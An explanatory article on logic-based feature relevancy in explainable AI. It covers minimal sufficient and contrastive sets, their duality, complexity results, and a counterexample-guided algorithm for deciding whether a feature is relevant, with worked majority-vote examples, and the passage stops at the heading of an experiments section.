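# General-purpose algorithms for feature relevancy in black-box machine-learning models

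## What does it mean to explain a black-box prediction by its features?

A classifier is a program that takes a description of a case and assigns the case to one of a few classes. A bank's classifier might take an applicant's income, age and debts and return "will repay" or "will default". In machine learning, a training procedure fits the classifier to past cases. The result (a hundred decision trees that vote, say, or a neural network with millions of weights) is usually too large for a person to follow, which is why people call such models black boxes. Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the field that tries to explain what these models return, and a very common kind of explanation is a list of the input features that mattered.

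An algorithm can't compute whether a feature mattered to a prediction until "mattered" is defined. Under one definition from logic, a feature is relevant to a prediction if its value belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Some algorithms decide relevancy for only one kind of model, such as decision trees. General-purpose algorithms decide or approximate it for many kinds, and how well they can do so depends heavily on how much of the model the user can see.

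### The majority example

A classifier has features numbered 1 to m. Each feature has a domain, the set of values it can take, such as 0 or 1 for a yes/no feature, a range of numbers for an age, or a list of names for a region. The feature space is the set of all combinations of one value per feature. The classifier is a function, usually written κ (kappa), that maps every point of the feature space to a class. It must not be constant, since there is nothing to explain if every point gets the same class. An instance is a point v together with the class c that the classifier gives it.

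Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, illustrate these terms with a classifier small enough to check by hand. It has four features, each 0 or 1, so the feature space has 16 points. The class is 1 when x1 + x2 + x3 is at least 2, and 0 otherwise, so the majority value of the first three features decides the class and x4 has no effect. The instance to be explained is (1,1,1,1), which gets class 1.

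### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether feature 1 matters here could mean at least three things.

The question could be whether a feature helps guarantee this prediction. If x1 and x2 are held at 1, the sum is at least 2 whatever the values of x3 and x4. Neither value is enough alone. For example, if only x1 is held, the point (1,0,0,1) is still possible, and it gets class 0. Features 1 and 2 are therefore a minimal set that guarantees class 1, as are features 1 and 3, and features 2 and 3. Feature 4 is not in any such pair. This kind of answer starts from one instance, but the guarantee covers the whole feature space.

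Someone asking for an explanation might instead want to know how much the feature changes the output on average. Half of the 16 points get class 1. Among the eight points where x1 = 1, three quarters do, so learning that x1 = 1 raises the average from one half to three quarters, while learning that x4 = 1 does not change it. LIME and SHAP, the two most widely used explanation tools, answer this type of question. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions around the instance, and SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Their formulas are more elaborate than the average above, but they also return one number per feature. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, calls this feature attribution and contrasts it with feature selection, where the explanation is a set of features.

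Finally, they may want to know whether the model uses the feature at all. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) calls a feature useful if there is at least one input at which changing that feature alone changes the class. Feature 1 is useful because (1,1,0,0) gets class 1 and (0,1,0,0) gets class 0. Feature 4 is not useful. Usefulness is a property of the whole model and doesn't depend on any particular instance.

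At (1,1,1,1) the three questions sort the features in the same way, which may be why people confuse them. At the neighbouring point (1,1,0,1), which also gets class 1, they give different answers about feature 3. The only minimal set that guarantees class 1 there is features 1 and 2. Feature 3 has the value 0, which counts against class 1, so it cannot help to guarantee it. Yet the model does use feature 3, and learning that x3 = 0 lowers the average from a half to a quarter. Critics of Shapley values have objected to this kind of mismatch. Capdevielle and Cifuentes report that the values can be non-zero for features that are logically irrelevant, and zero for relevant ones.

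If a feature is not useful, it never helps to guarantee the class. Changing it never changes the class, so any set of features that guarantees the class still does so without it. The converse is false, as feature 3 shows.

Averages also depend on how the inputs are weighted, while the other two questions do not. Suppose that features 2 and 3 always agree in the available data. Flipping feature 1 then never changes the class of any case in the data, so an average over those cases gives feature 1 an effect of zero. The logical questions cover all 16 points, including those where features 2 and 3 disagree. This is useful if unforeseen inputs are a concern, but if those points cannot occur, a feature may count as relevant only because of impossible cases, such as a four-year-old with a mortgage.

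The right question about a prediction depends on who is asking. A developer who wants to debug a model is helped by knowing which features it uses on at least one input. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that a designer who understands a model's predictions can improve it by reworking the features, tuning its parameters or replacing it. An auditor may want to know whether a sensitive feature such as age, gender or ethnic origin can occur in an explanation of a given decision, a use of relevancy considered in *Solving Explainability Queries with Quantification* (Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023). A rejected loan applicant is asking only about the decision on their own application.

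These people also have different levels of access to the model. The developer can normally inspect all of it, while an outside auditor may have only an interface that returns predictions, or just a file of past decisions.

### Four levels of access

Query access, which lets a user submit inputs and see outputs, is the weakest access that still allows experiments. LIME, SHAP and Anchors (a tool that returns an if-then rule for the prediction) all work this way. In the majority example, four queries are enough to check that features 1 and 2 guarantee class 1, because the model returns class 1 for every combination of x3 and x4 when x1 and x2 are held at 1. A single query can refute a claimed guarantee, but confirming one by queries alone requires trying every combination of the free features, those that aren't held fixed, unless something else is known about the model. Each additional free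 binary feature doubles the number of queries, so thirty of them require more than a billion, and a free real-valued feature has infinitely many values to try.

In *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) describe most model-agnostic methods as heuristics with no theoretical guarantee on the quality or size of their explanations. They know of only one earlier result, by Blanc and co-authors, that obtains guarantees from query access alone, and those guarantees are probabilistic.

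A second kind of access is a fixed sample of predictions, a table of inputs with the class the model gave to each. According to *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2025), the table can come from queries to the model, the training data, or both. Checking every row takes little computation. An algorithm can test features 1 and 2 by searching the table for a row where both are 1 and the class is 0. If there is no such row, these two feature values guarantee class 1 within the sample.

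Checking an explanation against only part of the feature space can make an irrelevant feature look relevant. Suppose a table contains three rows from the majority example: (1,1,1,1) with class 1, and (0,0,1,1) and (0,1,0,0), both with class 0. Features 2 and 4 together guarantee class 1, since only the first row has a 1 in both places, and neither feature guarantees it alone. Feature 4 therefore looks relevant, although the model ignores it. Adding the point (0,1,0,1), with class 0, is enough to show that the pair doesn't guarantee class 1, but any table that omits part of the feature space leaves some room for this sort of error.

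The third is the sufficiency test, which takes a set of features and checks whether the model predicts class c for every point in the feature space that matches v on those features. The relevancy algorithm of Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva uses the model only through this test, so the test for random forests can be replaced with one for another model family without changing the rest of the algorithm.

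But the algorithm needs a test that rules out every counterexample, in a space that is usually far too large to search by querying the model. In practice, someone has to translate the model into logical constraints and run an automated reasoner on them. For a random forest, the constraints cover every path through every tree and the counting of votes. The test therefore depends completely on the model's internals, even though the algorithm that calls it can work without access to them.

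Monotonic classifiers, where raising a feature's value never lowers the class, are one exception. The majority example is monotonic, so testing features 1 and 2 there takes a single query, at (1,1,0,0), which sets the free features x3 and x4 to their lowest values. The model returns class 1 at this point, and raising x3 or x4 cannot lower the class, so every other way of filling them in also gives class 1. This works only if the tester already knows that the model is monotonic, which the queries themselves do not establish.

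The fourth level is the full model, with a method that exploits its particular structure. For the majority example, that could be as simple as checking that x4 does not occur in the formula. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* notes that full access has drawbacks, because logical encodings are hard to construct for some models, such as kernel-based support vector machines, and sharing a model's full details is a problem when the model encodes sensitive data.

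Researchers apply "model-agnostic" and "general-purpose" to methods at the first three levels, but not very consistently. For Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, a model-agnostic method treats the original model as a black box, either by learning a simpler model from its predictions or by perturbing inputs and observing the response. *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses "model-agnostic" for explanations computed from a sample. Marques-Silva calls a method "model-aware" if it works on a logical representation of the model, and model-agnostic if it needs no knowledge of the model. By that standard, a relevancy algorithm that runs on a sufficiency test for random forests is model-aware. Its inventors call it general-purpose, which is a safer term because they claim that it works for any classifier with a logical representation.

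"Black box" has the same ambiguity. Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva note that random forests generally count as black-box models, meaning that people cannot understand them. The term here does not mean that the trees are hidden, since the researchers' method needs access to them.

### SAT solvers and the cost of an answer

A sufficiency test often uses a SAT solver, a program that takes a logical formula over true/false variables and either finds an assignment that makes the formula true or proves that none exists. The test gives the solver a formula that is true exactly when the features being tested have their values in v and the class is not c. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the set of features is sufficient. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample, which for feature 1 alone in the majority example might be (1,0,0,1).

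Complexity theory classifies such questions by difficulty, measured by how the work of answering them grows with the size of the input. Three classes come up often in this field.

P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input's size. Computer scientists treat these problems as tractable, though an algorithm can still be slow if the power is large.

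NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability is the standard example, with the satisfying assignment as the proof. Satisfiability is also among the hardest problems in NP, and no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time on all inputs.

The complexity class Σ₂ᴾ (Sigma-2-P) contains problems of the form "there is a choice such that for all inputs, some easily checked condition holds". Relevancy has this form because feature t is relevant if there is a set of features containing t such that all inputs that agree with v on the set have class c, and this guarantee fails once t is dropped. Most researchers believe the hardest problems of this form are harder than anything in NP, because checking a proposed set still means ruling out a counterexample anywhere in the feature space.

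The complexity of deciding whether a feature is relevant depends on the model. Huang, Cooper and colleagues place the problem in P for decision trees and in Σ₂ᴾ for random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. For monotonic classifiers, testing whether a set of features is sufficient takes little computation, as the single query above suggests. Yet the same paper proves that deciding relevancy for them is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Each test covers only one set, and the number of candidate sets doubles with every added feature. Eight sets contain feature 1 in the majority example, and more than 500 million would contain it if there were thirty features.

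These hardness results all concern the worst case. SAT solvers routinely solve industrial formulas with millions of variables, but they take impractically long on some very small formulas that theorists have built to be hard. Under the usual assumptions, a hardness result therefore rules out a method that is fast for every model in a family, but the time needed for a particular model can only be found by running the algorithm.

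## When is a feature relevant, necessary or irrelevant to a prediction?

The definition of relevancy starts from a formula for when a set of features guarantees a class. Take an instance v with class c, and a set S of features. S is sufficient if

∀x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ S) → κ(x) = c

where F is the feature space. In words, every point that agrees with v on the features in S gets class c.

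The full set of features is always sufficient, since v is the only point that agrees with v on every feature. The empty set is never sufficient, because it places no condition on x and the classifier is not constant.

Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. If S is sufficient and T contains S, then any point that agrees with v on T also agrees with v on S, so it gets class c. This property of sufficiency is called monotonicity. It holds for every classifier, including those that are not monotonic in the sense of the previous section.

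A minimal sufficient set is a sufficient set with no sufficient proper subset. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists "abductive explanation" (AXp), "prime implicant explanation" and "sufficient reason" as other names for it.

Checking minimality directly would mean testing every proper subset of S, and a set of 30 features has more than a billion of them. Monotonicity reduces this to 30 tests, one for each feature, because if no single feature can be dropped from S, no group of features can be dropped either. If a proper subset R of S were sufficient, it would lack some feature j of S and so be contained in S without j. By monotonicity, S without j would then be sufficient too, so j could be dropped on its own.

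This also gives a simple way to find one minimal sufficient set. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes the algorithm for a SAT-style test. It starts with all the features and tries to remove each in turn. If the solver finds a counterexample after a removal, the algorithm puts the feature back. Otherwise, it leaves the feature out. One pass is enough because if removing a feature makes a set insufficient, every sufficient subset of that set must contain the feature.

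In the majority example at (1,1,1,1), suppose the algorithm tries to remove the features in numerical order. It can remove feature 1 because features 2, 3 and 4 are still sufficient. It must then keep features 2 and 3 but can remove feature 4, so it returns {2,3}. If it starts with feature 3 instead, it returns {1,2}. A single run therefore proves that the features it returns are relevant, but it doesn't show whether the features it removed are relevant. The first run removed feature 1, which is relevant because the second run returned it.

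### Some, all or none of the minimal sets

For a given instance, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, necessary if it belongs to all of them, and irrelevant if it belongs to none.

At (1,1,1,1) in the majority example, the minimal sufficient sets are the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}, so features 1 to 3 are relevant and feature 4 is irrelevant. No feature is necessary, since each is missing from at least one pair.

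Huang, Cooper and colleagues give a second example, also with four binary features, that does include a necessary one. The class is 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, if x1 and x4 are both 1, or if x3 and x4 are both 1, and otherwise it is 0. The instance is (0,1,0,0), with class 0. Since x2 is 1, changing x1 to 1 would change the class to 1, so guaranteeing class 0 requires fixing x1 at 0. The class could then be 1 only if x3 and x4 were both 1, and fixing either of them at 0 prevents this. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {1,3} and {1,4}. Feature 1 is necessary, features 3 and 4 are relevant but not necessary, and feature 2 is irrelevant.

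Given a complete list of the minimal sufficient sets, we can decide whether a feature is relevant by searching the list for it. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that this takes time proportional to the length of the list. But the list can be very long. A majority vote over 31 binary features, all equal to 1, has more than 300 million minimal sufficient sets.

A feature t is relevant if there is at least one witness for it, meaning a sufficient set S that contains t and stops being sufficient without t. The witness need not be minimal. Every minimal sufficient subset of S must contain t, because otherwise it would also be a subset of S without t, and monotonicity would make S without t sufficient. In the majority example, {1,2,4} is a witness for feature 1 even though feature 4 contributes nothing.

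### Contrastive sets and duality

A sufficient set explains why the model returned this class. A rejected loan applicant may care more about what would change the answer. A set of features is contrastive if some point differs from v only on features in that set and gets a class other than c. A minimal contrastive set (CXp) is a contrastive set with no contrastive proper subset.

In the example with the necessary feature, changing x1 alone turns (0,1,0,0) into (1,1,0,0), which gets class 1. So {1} is a minimal contrastive set. If x1 stays at 0, the class changes only when both x3 and x4 change, so {3,4} is the only other minimal contrastive set.

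The two kinds of set are closely related. A hitting set for a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them, and it is minimal if no element can be dropped. The minimal hitting sets of {1} and {3,4} are {1,3} and {1,4}, which are exactly the minimal sufficient sets. It works the other way round too: the minimal hitting sets of {1,3} and {1,4} are {1} and {3,4}. (In the majority example at (1,1,1,1), both collections happen to consist of the same three pairs.)

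This duality holds for every classifier and instance. Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021), in *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers*, credit the proof to Ignatiev and co-authors, who built on Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems. The argument is short:

- Suppose that S shares no feature with some contrastive set Y. Some point differs from v only on Y and has a different class. That point agrees with v on S, so S is not sufficient.
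- Suppose instead that S is not sufficient. Then some point agrees with v on S but has a different class. The features on which it differs from v form a contrastive set outside S, and any minimal contrastive set inside that one is also outside S.

So the sufficient sets are exactly the sets that hit every minimal contrastive set, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets. The reverse also holds. A set Y is contrastive exactly when the features outside Y are not sufficient, which happens exactly when Y hits every minimal sufficient set.

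It follows that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive set. Let t belong to a minimal sufficient set S. Removing t from S leaves a set that is not sufficient and therefore fails to hit some minimal contrastive set Y. Since S itself hits Y, t must be the only feature that S and Y share. Swapping the roles of the two kinds of set proves the converse.

This result is useful when contrastive sets are easier to list than sufficient ones, as they are for decision trees. A tree's prediction changes only if the input follows a path that ends in another class. Huang, Izza and colleagues show that each such path contributes at most one minimal contrastive set, so a tree has no more of these sets than it has paths. An algorithm can list the sets from all these paths, discard any that contain another, and check whether t occurs in any that remain, so relevancy for decision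 trees is in P.

Duality also implies that a feature t is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the class. If {t} is a contrastive set, every sufficient set must contain t, because sufficient sets intersect all contrastive sets. If {t} is not contrastive, the other features are sufficient, so some minimal sufficient set leaves t out. Necessity is therefore far easier to test by queries than relevancy.

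### Useful features

A feature is useful if changing it alone alters the class at some point, and necessary if this happens at the instance v. A useful feature can therefore be irrelevant to a particular instance, as feature 3 of the majority example is at (1,1,0,1).

Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that a feature is useful exactly when it is relevant to at least one instance, and also exactly when it is necessary for at least one. If changing a feature t alone changes the class at some point, then t is necessary at that point and so relevant there. A feature that is not useful is relevant to no instance, because no guarantee depends on it.

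A feature can appear in a model's formula without being relevant to any prediction. *Logic-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example from the European Economic Community of 1958. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 votes to pass. This voting rule is a classifier with one binary feature per country, and Luxembourg's feature has a positive weight. But the votes of the other five countries always add up to an even number, so their total is either at least 12 or at most 10. Luxembourg's single vote can't change the result in either case, so its feature is irrelevant to every prediction.

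Capdevielle and Cifuentes also score a feature's usefulness by counting the points at which it is necessary. In the majority example, flipping feature 1 changes the class whenever features 2 and 3 disagree, which they do at 8 of the 16 points. Features 1, 2 and 3 therefore score 8 each, and feature 4 scores 0.

### From abduction to classifiers

Relevancy is an older idea than explainable AI and was studied earlier in research on abduction. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would explain it, as a mechanic does when a car won't start. Several sets of hypotheses may explain the same observation. A hypothesis is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets and necessary if it belongs to all of them. Huang, Cooper and colleagues trace relevancy and necessity to papers on logic-based abduction by Friedrich, Gottlob and Nejdl (1990), Selman and Levesque (1990),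 and Eiter and Gottlob (1995). None of these papers covered the families of classifiers used in machine learning. We can apply abduction to a classifier by treating the prediction as the observation and each statement "feature i has the value vᵢ" as a hypothesis.

The question reappeared in machine learning in 2021, when Huang, Izza and colleagues called it the explanation membership problem and wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had studied the underlying logical question in detail. Capdevielle and Cifuentes credit another 2021 paper, by Audemard and co-authors, with introducing relevant and necessary features and solving the problem for decision trees with binary features.

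A follow-up on logical circuits, *On Deciding Feature Membership in Explanations of SDD & Related Classifiers* (2022), used the name "feature membership". Later in 2022, Huang, Cooper and colleagues connected the problem to work on abduction and adopted the terms "relevancy" and "necessity" from it. Anyone searching the literature has to try all these names.

### How well does the definition fit?

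Relevancy is a yes-or-no property. Marques-Silva's lecture has another voting example, in which seven members hold 12, 9, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1 votes and the quota is 21. If everyone votes yes, the minimal sufficient sets are {1,2}, {1,3,4,5}, {1,3,4,6} and {1,3,4,7}. All seven members are relevant, so relevancy does not distinguish the member with 12 votes from a member with one. Only member 1 is necessary, because the others cannot reach the quota without those 12 votes, so necessity does not distinguish among the other six.

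The definition also gives a rare exception the same weight as a common one. Suppose that a classifier has 21 binary features and returns class 1 only when x1 = 1 and at least one other feature is 1. Consider the instance where every feature is 1. If we fix x1 at 1, the class is 1 at all but one of the 1,048,576 remaining points, the exception being the point where the other twenty features are all 0. Feature 1 is therefore not sufficient alone, but fixing any one of the other features at 1 as well guarantees class 1. The minimal sufficient sets are {1,2}, {1,3} and so on up to {1,21}, so all 21 features are relevant, even though most people would say that feature 1 decided the prediction.

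Relaxing the definition to tolerate some exceptions, for instance by accepting any set that secures the class at 75% or more of the matching points, breaks monotonicity. In the majority example at (1,1,0,1), holding feature 1 secures class 1 at 75% of the points, but also holding feature 3 at 0 reduces this to 50%. A set can then pass the test while a larger set containing it fails, so dropping one feature at a time, the simple method that the strict definition allows, no longer proves that a set is minimal.

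Another limitation, which *Beyond Explaining Predictions* points out, is that a minimal sufficient set guarantees the predicted class but not the model's confidence in it. Suppose a bank's model rejects applicants whose estimated risk of default is 50% or more. A feature that can move an applicant's estimated risk from 5% to 45%, but never to the threshold, may be irrelevant to the approval. This is probably the right answer for the applicant, whose loan is approved either way, but it is less satisfactory for a bank that uses the same estimate to set interest rates.

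The share of features that are relevant in practice depends on the model. In experiments by Huang, Cooper and colleagues, it ranged from 35% to 100% of the features tested. Capdevielle and Cifuentes conclude that relevancy may be too weak to rank features properly. They also worry that necessity is such a strong condition that it may be of limited use for explanation.

### Counting sets and testing groups

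Capdevielle and Cifuentes propose two refinements. One is to count the minimal sufficient sets that contain a feature. This works well in the example with 21 features, because feature 1 is in all twenty sets and every other feature is in only one. Dividing the count by the total number of sets gives a score between 0 and 1, known as formal feature attribution. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) describes this score as an unbiased measure of a feature's influence.

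The seven-member vote gives reason to doubt that. Member 1 is in all four minimal sets and scores 100%. Members 3 and 4, with four votes each, are in three sets and score 75%. Member 2 has nine votes but is in only one set, so it scores 25%, the same as each member with a single vote. This happens because members 5, 6 and 7 are interchangeable, so essentially the same coalition is counted three times. If two of them left and the quota stayed at 21, the minimal sets would be {1,2} and {1,3,4,5}, and member 2's score would double to 50% with the same nine votes. Many near-duplicate features in a model could distort the counts in the same way. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) instead takes its scores from game theory, where both indices measure voting power.

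Counting is also computationally hard: Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that it is #P-complete even for decision trees with binary features. The class #P is the counterpart of NP in which the task is to count solutions rather than decide whether one exists. Deciding whether a feature belongs to at least k minimal sufficient sets is easier when k is small. For a tree with n features and N nodes, their algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to k·n^(k+2)·N. Ignoring constant factors, a tree with 20 features and 1,000 nodes requires about 8 million steps for k = 1 and more than 6 trillion for k = 5.

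Their other refinement is to check whether several features belong to the same minimal sufficient set. This can distinguish features that work together from features that substitute for each other. In the seven-member vote, members 3 and 5 share a minimal set. Members 5 and 6 are both relevant but do not share one, because either can supply the last vote.

The algorithm for this question relies on duality. Each feature in a minimal sufficient set must be the only one in that set that belongs to some minimal contrastive set; otherwise that feature could be dropped. So the algorithm assigns a contrastive set to each feature in the group, rules out all the other features in those sets, and checks whether every contrastive set still contains at least one remaining feature. If so, the answer is yes. If not, the algorithm tries another assignment.

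The minimal contrastive sets in the vote are {1}, {2,3}, {2,4} and {2,5,6,7}. For members 3 and 5, the algorithm can assign {2,3} to member 3 and {2,5,6,7} to member 5, which rules out members 2, 6 and 7. The remaining members, 1, 3, 4 and 5, hit all four sets, so the answer is yes. Members 5 and 6 both occur only in {2,5,6,7}, so the algorithm would have to assign that set to both. This would rule out all four of its members and leave none to hit it, so the answer is no.

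Each feature added to the group multiplies the number of assignments. For a tree with 20 features and 1,000 nodes, the bound is about 20 million steps for a single feature, 20 billion for a pair and 20 trillion for a group of three, again ignoring constant factors. The problem is NP-complete when the group can be any size. These bounds apply only to decision trees. In model families where relevancy is already intractable for a single feature, neither refinement is easier, because each includes ordinary relevancy as a special case.

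## How does the general-purpose algorithm decide relevancy?

The algorithm of Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva decides whether a feature t is relevant by looking for a witness, which is a sufficient set that contains t and stops being sufficient when t is removed. As the previous section showed, every minimal sufficient set inside a witness contains t, so a single witness proves that t is relevant. Conversely, if t is relevant, any minimal sufficient set that contains t is a witness.

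The algorithm can therefore look for witnesses instead of minimal sufficient sets. Confirming a minimal sufficient set takes one test for the set and one for each of its features, while confirming a witness takes only two tests, however many features there are.

Witnesses are also more common than minimal sets. At (1,1,1,1) in the majority example, feature 1 belongs to two minimal sufficient sets, {1,2} and {1,3}, but it has four witnesses, because {1,2,4} and {1,3,4} are also witnesses.

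### The loop

There are usually too many sets containing t to test them all, so the algorithm uses each failed attempt to exclude other sets as well. It keeps track of the exclusions in a logical formula with one true/false variable per feature, where "true" means that the feature is in the set. The formula is a list of clauses, and a clause requires at least one of several conditions to hold. At the start, the only requirement is that t is in the set. The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

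1. A SAT solver looks for a set P that satisfies the formula. If there is none, the algorithm stops and reports that t is irrelevant.
2. The algorithm tests whether P is sufficient. If it isn't, the algorithm adds a clause that requires at least one feature from outside P and goes back to step 1.
3. The algorithm tests whether P without t is sufficient. If it isn't, P is a witness, and the algorithm stops and reports that t is relevant.
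4. Otherwise, the algorithm adds a clause that forbids the features of P other than t from all appearing together, and goes back to step 1.

If the answer is "yes", dropping features from P one at a time gives a minimal sufficient set. This set always contains t, so the user gets an explanation that includes t.

Suppose we test whether feature 1 is relevant in the majority example, and the solver first returns {1}. This set is not sufficient, so the algorithm adds a clause requiring feature 2, 3 or 4. The solver might then return {1,2}, which is sufficient. Removing feature 1 leaves {2}, which is not sufficient. So {1,2} is a witness, and the algorithm reports that feature 1 is relevant after trying two sets.

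Feature 4 takes longer because the algorithm has to rule out every set that contains it. One possible run is:

| Round | Set proposed | Sufficient? | Sufficient without 4? | New clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {4} | no | | include 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | {1,4} | no | | include 2 or 3 |
| 3 | {1,2,4} | yes | yes | not both 1 and 2 |
| 4 | {1,3,4} | yes | yes | not both 1 and 3 |
| 5 | {2,3,4} | yes | yes | not both 2 and 3 |
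| 6 | {2,4} | no | | include 1 or 3 |
| 7 | {3,4} | no | | include 1 or 2 |

The solver then finds that no set satisfies the formula. The clauses from rounds 3, 4 and 5 allow at most one of features 1, 2 and 3, while those from rounds 2, 6 and 7 require at least two. Feature 4 is therefore irrelevant. The algorithm tried seven of the eight sets that contain feature 4. It skipped {1,2,3,4} because the clause from round 3 had already excluded it.

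The preprint by Huang, Cooper and colleagues shows the first five rounds of this run, but the fifth contains a mistake. Both {2,3,4} and {2,3} are sufficient, so the algorithm should forbid features 2 and 3 from appearing together. The printed run instead adds a clause requiring feature 1, which leaves no sets to propose, so it stops without testing {2,4} or {3,4}. Its answer is still correct because neither set is a witness, but the same mistake could exclude a witness on another model.

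### Why the answer is correct

The algorithm gives the right answer because its clauses never exclude a witness.

The clause from step 2 excludes P and all its subsets. Since P is not sufficient, none of its subsets can be sufficient either.

The clause from step 4 excludes every set that contains P. Let Q be one of these sets. The algorithm has just found that P without t is sufficient. Q without t contains P without t, so it is sufficient too, which means Q is not a witness.

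Any witness therefore satisfies every clause that the algorithm adds, so if the solver runs out of sets before the algorithm finds a witness, none exists. The loop must stop because each new clause excludes at least the set that the solver has just proposed, and there are only finitely many sets.

Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva classify the method as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a technique that Clarke and co-authors developed for checking hardware and software designs. The abstraction is a deliberately oversized collection that at first includes every set containing t. Each failed set is a counterexample that the algorithm uses to shrink the collection.

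All of this assumes that the sufficiency test never makes a mistake. A test that checks only part of the feature space can make an irrelevant feature look relevant, as explained in the first section. In this loop, such a test can also make a relevant feature look irrelevant. If the test accepts P without t because it missed a counterexample, step 4 excludes P, which may have been the only witness.

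### How many rounds can it take?

Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva prove that the loop runs at most 2^m times for m features, the number of ways to set the m variables. Since every proposed set must contain t, at most half of these settings can occur.

An unlucky order of proposals can reach that number whenever t is irrelevant. If the solver proposes the insufficient sets first, from smallest to largest, each new clause excludes only one set that the earlier clauses had not. The same happens if the solver then proposes the sufficient sets from largest to smallest.

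Better luck doesn't always help. One example is the majority vote over 31 binary features from the previous section, with a 32nd feature added that has no effect. Any 16 of the voting features form a minimal sufficient set. An algorithm that learns about the model only through sufficiency tests has to test all 300,540,195 of these sets before it can be sure that feature 32 is irrelevant.

To see why, suppose the algorithm skipped a set K of 16 voting features. A second classifier could match the majority vote everywhere except at the point where the features in K are 1 and all the others, including feature 32, are 0. The majority vote gives this point class 1, and the second classifier gives it class 0. For the second classifier, K is no longer sufficient, but K together with feature 32 still is, so feature 32 is relevant. Every set other than K gives the same test result for both classifiers,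 so the algorithm would return the same answer for both, and one of the answers would be wrong.

Anyone who can read the formula for the vote can see that it doesn't include feature 32, but a sufficiency test doesn't reveal the formula.

### Shorter clauses

A clause that mentions k features excludes 2^(m−1−k) of the sets that contain t, so dropping one feature from the clause doubles the number of sets it excludes.

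To shorten a clause from step 2, the algorithm adds the features outside P to the set one at a time. If the set is still not sufficient, the algorithm leaves the new feature in the set and drops it from the clause. If the set becomes sufficient, the algorithm takes the feature out of the set again and keeps it in the clause. In round 1 of the run above, the set was {4} and the clause required feature 1, 2 or 3. Adding feature 1 gives {1,4}, which is not sufficient, so feature 1 is dropped from the clause. Adding feature 2 then gives {1,2,4}, which is sufficient, so feature 2 stays in the clause. Feature 3 also stays, because {1,3,4} is sufficient. The shorter clause requires feature 2 or 3. It also excludes {1,4}, so the run needs only six sets.

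For clauses from step 4, the algorithm instead starts with P without t and drops features for as long as the remaining ones are sufficient. The clause then has to forbid only the features that are left.

When fully shortened, a clause from step 2 lists the features of a minimal contrastive set, and a clause from step 4 lists the features of a minimal sufficient set that does not contain t. Since no clause occurs twice, the algorithm can't add more clauses than the total number of minimal contrastive and minimal sufficient sets. This limit is a big improvement for models with few such sets, but the vote with 31 features has more than 600 million.

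Shortening a clause this way takes one extra sufficiency test for each feature the algorithm tries to drop, but some shortening needs no extra tests. When a SAT solver proves that P without t is sufficient, it can also return an unsatisfiable core, which here means the fixed features it used in the proof. Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva suggest using only these features in the clause. A counterexample can also shorten a clause from step 2, because any sufficient set must include at least one of the features on which the counterexample differs from v. For instance, if the counterexample to {4} is (0,1,0,1), the clause needs to mention only features 1 and 3.

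In their experiments, Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva used the original long clauses to limit the number of sufficiency tests. The results below therefore don't show whether shortening them would have made the algorithm faster.

### Monotonic classifiers

Huang, Cooper and colleagues adapt the loop to monotonic classifiers, where raising a feature's value never lowers the class and query access is therefore enough. Their version also assumes that each feature has a lowest and a highest possible value. (If a feature such as debt lowers the class instead, reversing its scale solves the problem.)

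To test a set P of features, the algorithm queries two points that share the instance's values on P. All the other features take their lowest values at one point and their highest values at the other. Every point that agrees with the instance on P lies between these two points, and its class lies between their classes.

If the two queries return the same class, every point in between has that class too. The instance itself is one of these points, so the class is c and P is sufficient. If the queries return different classes, at least one of those classes is not c, so P is not sufficient. To test P without t, the algorithm sets t to its lowest and highest values as well. A round therefore takes at most four queries.

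In the run for feature 1, the algorithm tests {1} by comparing (1,0,0,0), which gets class 0, with (1,1,1,1), which gets class 1. The classes differ, so {1} is not sufficient. For {1,2}, the lowest point, (1,1,0,0), and the highest, (1,1,1,1), both get class 1, so {1,2} is sufficient. Lowering feature 1 as well gives (0,1,0,0), which gets class 0, so {1,2} is a witness.

The query at (1,1,1,1) is unnecessary here, since that point is the instance itself. With only two classes, one of the two queries is always redundant, because the prediction can change in only one direction. With three or more classes, both can matter. If a model rates loan applicants as poor, fair or good, a fair rating could go up or down.

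This version makes no assumption about how the classifier works internally. But if the classifier is not monotonic, both extremes can have class c while some point between them does not, and the algorithm can give a wrong answer without warning. Even when the classifier is monotonic, the number of rounds can still grow exponentially, as it does for the 31-feature vote.

### Experiments on random forests

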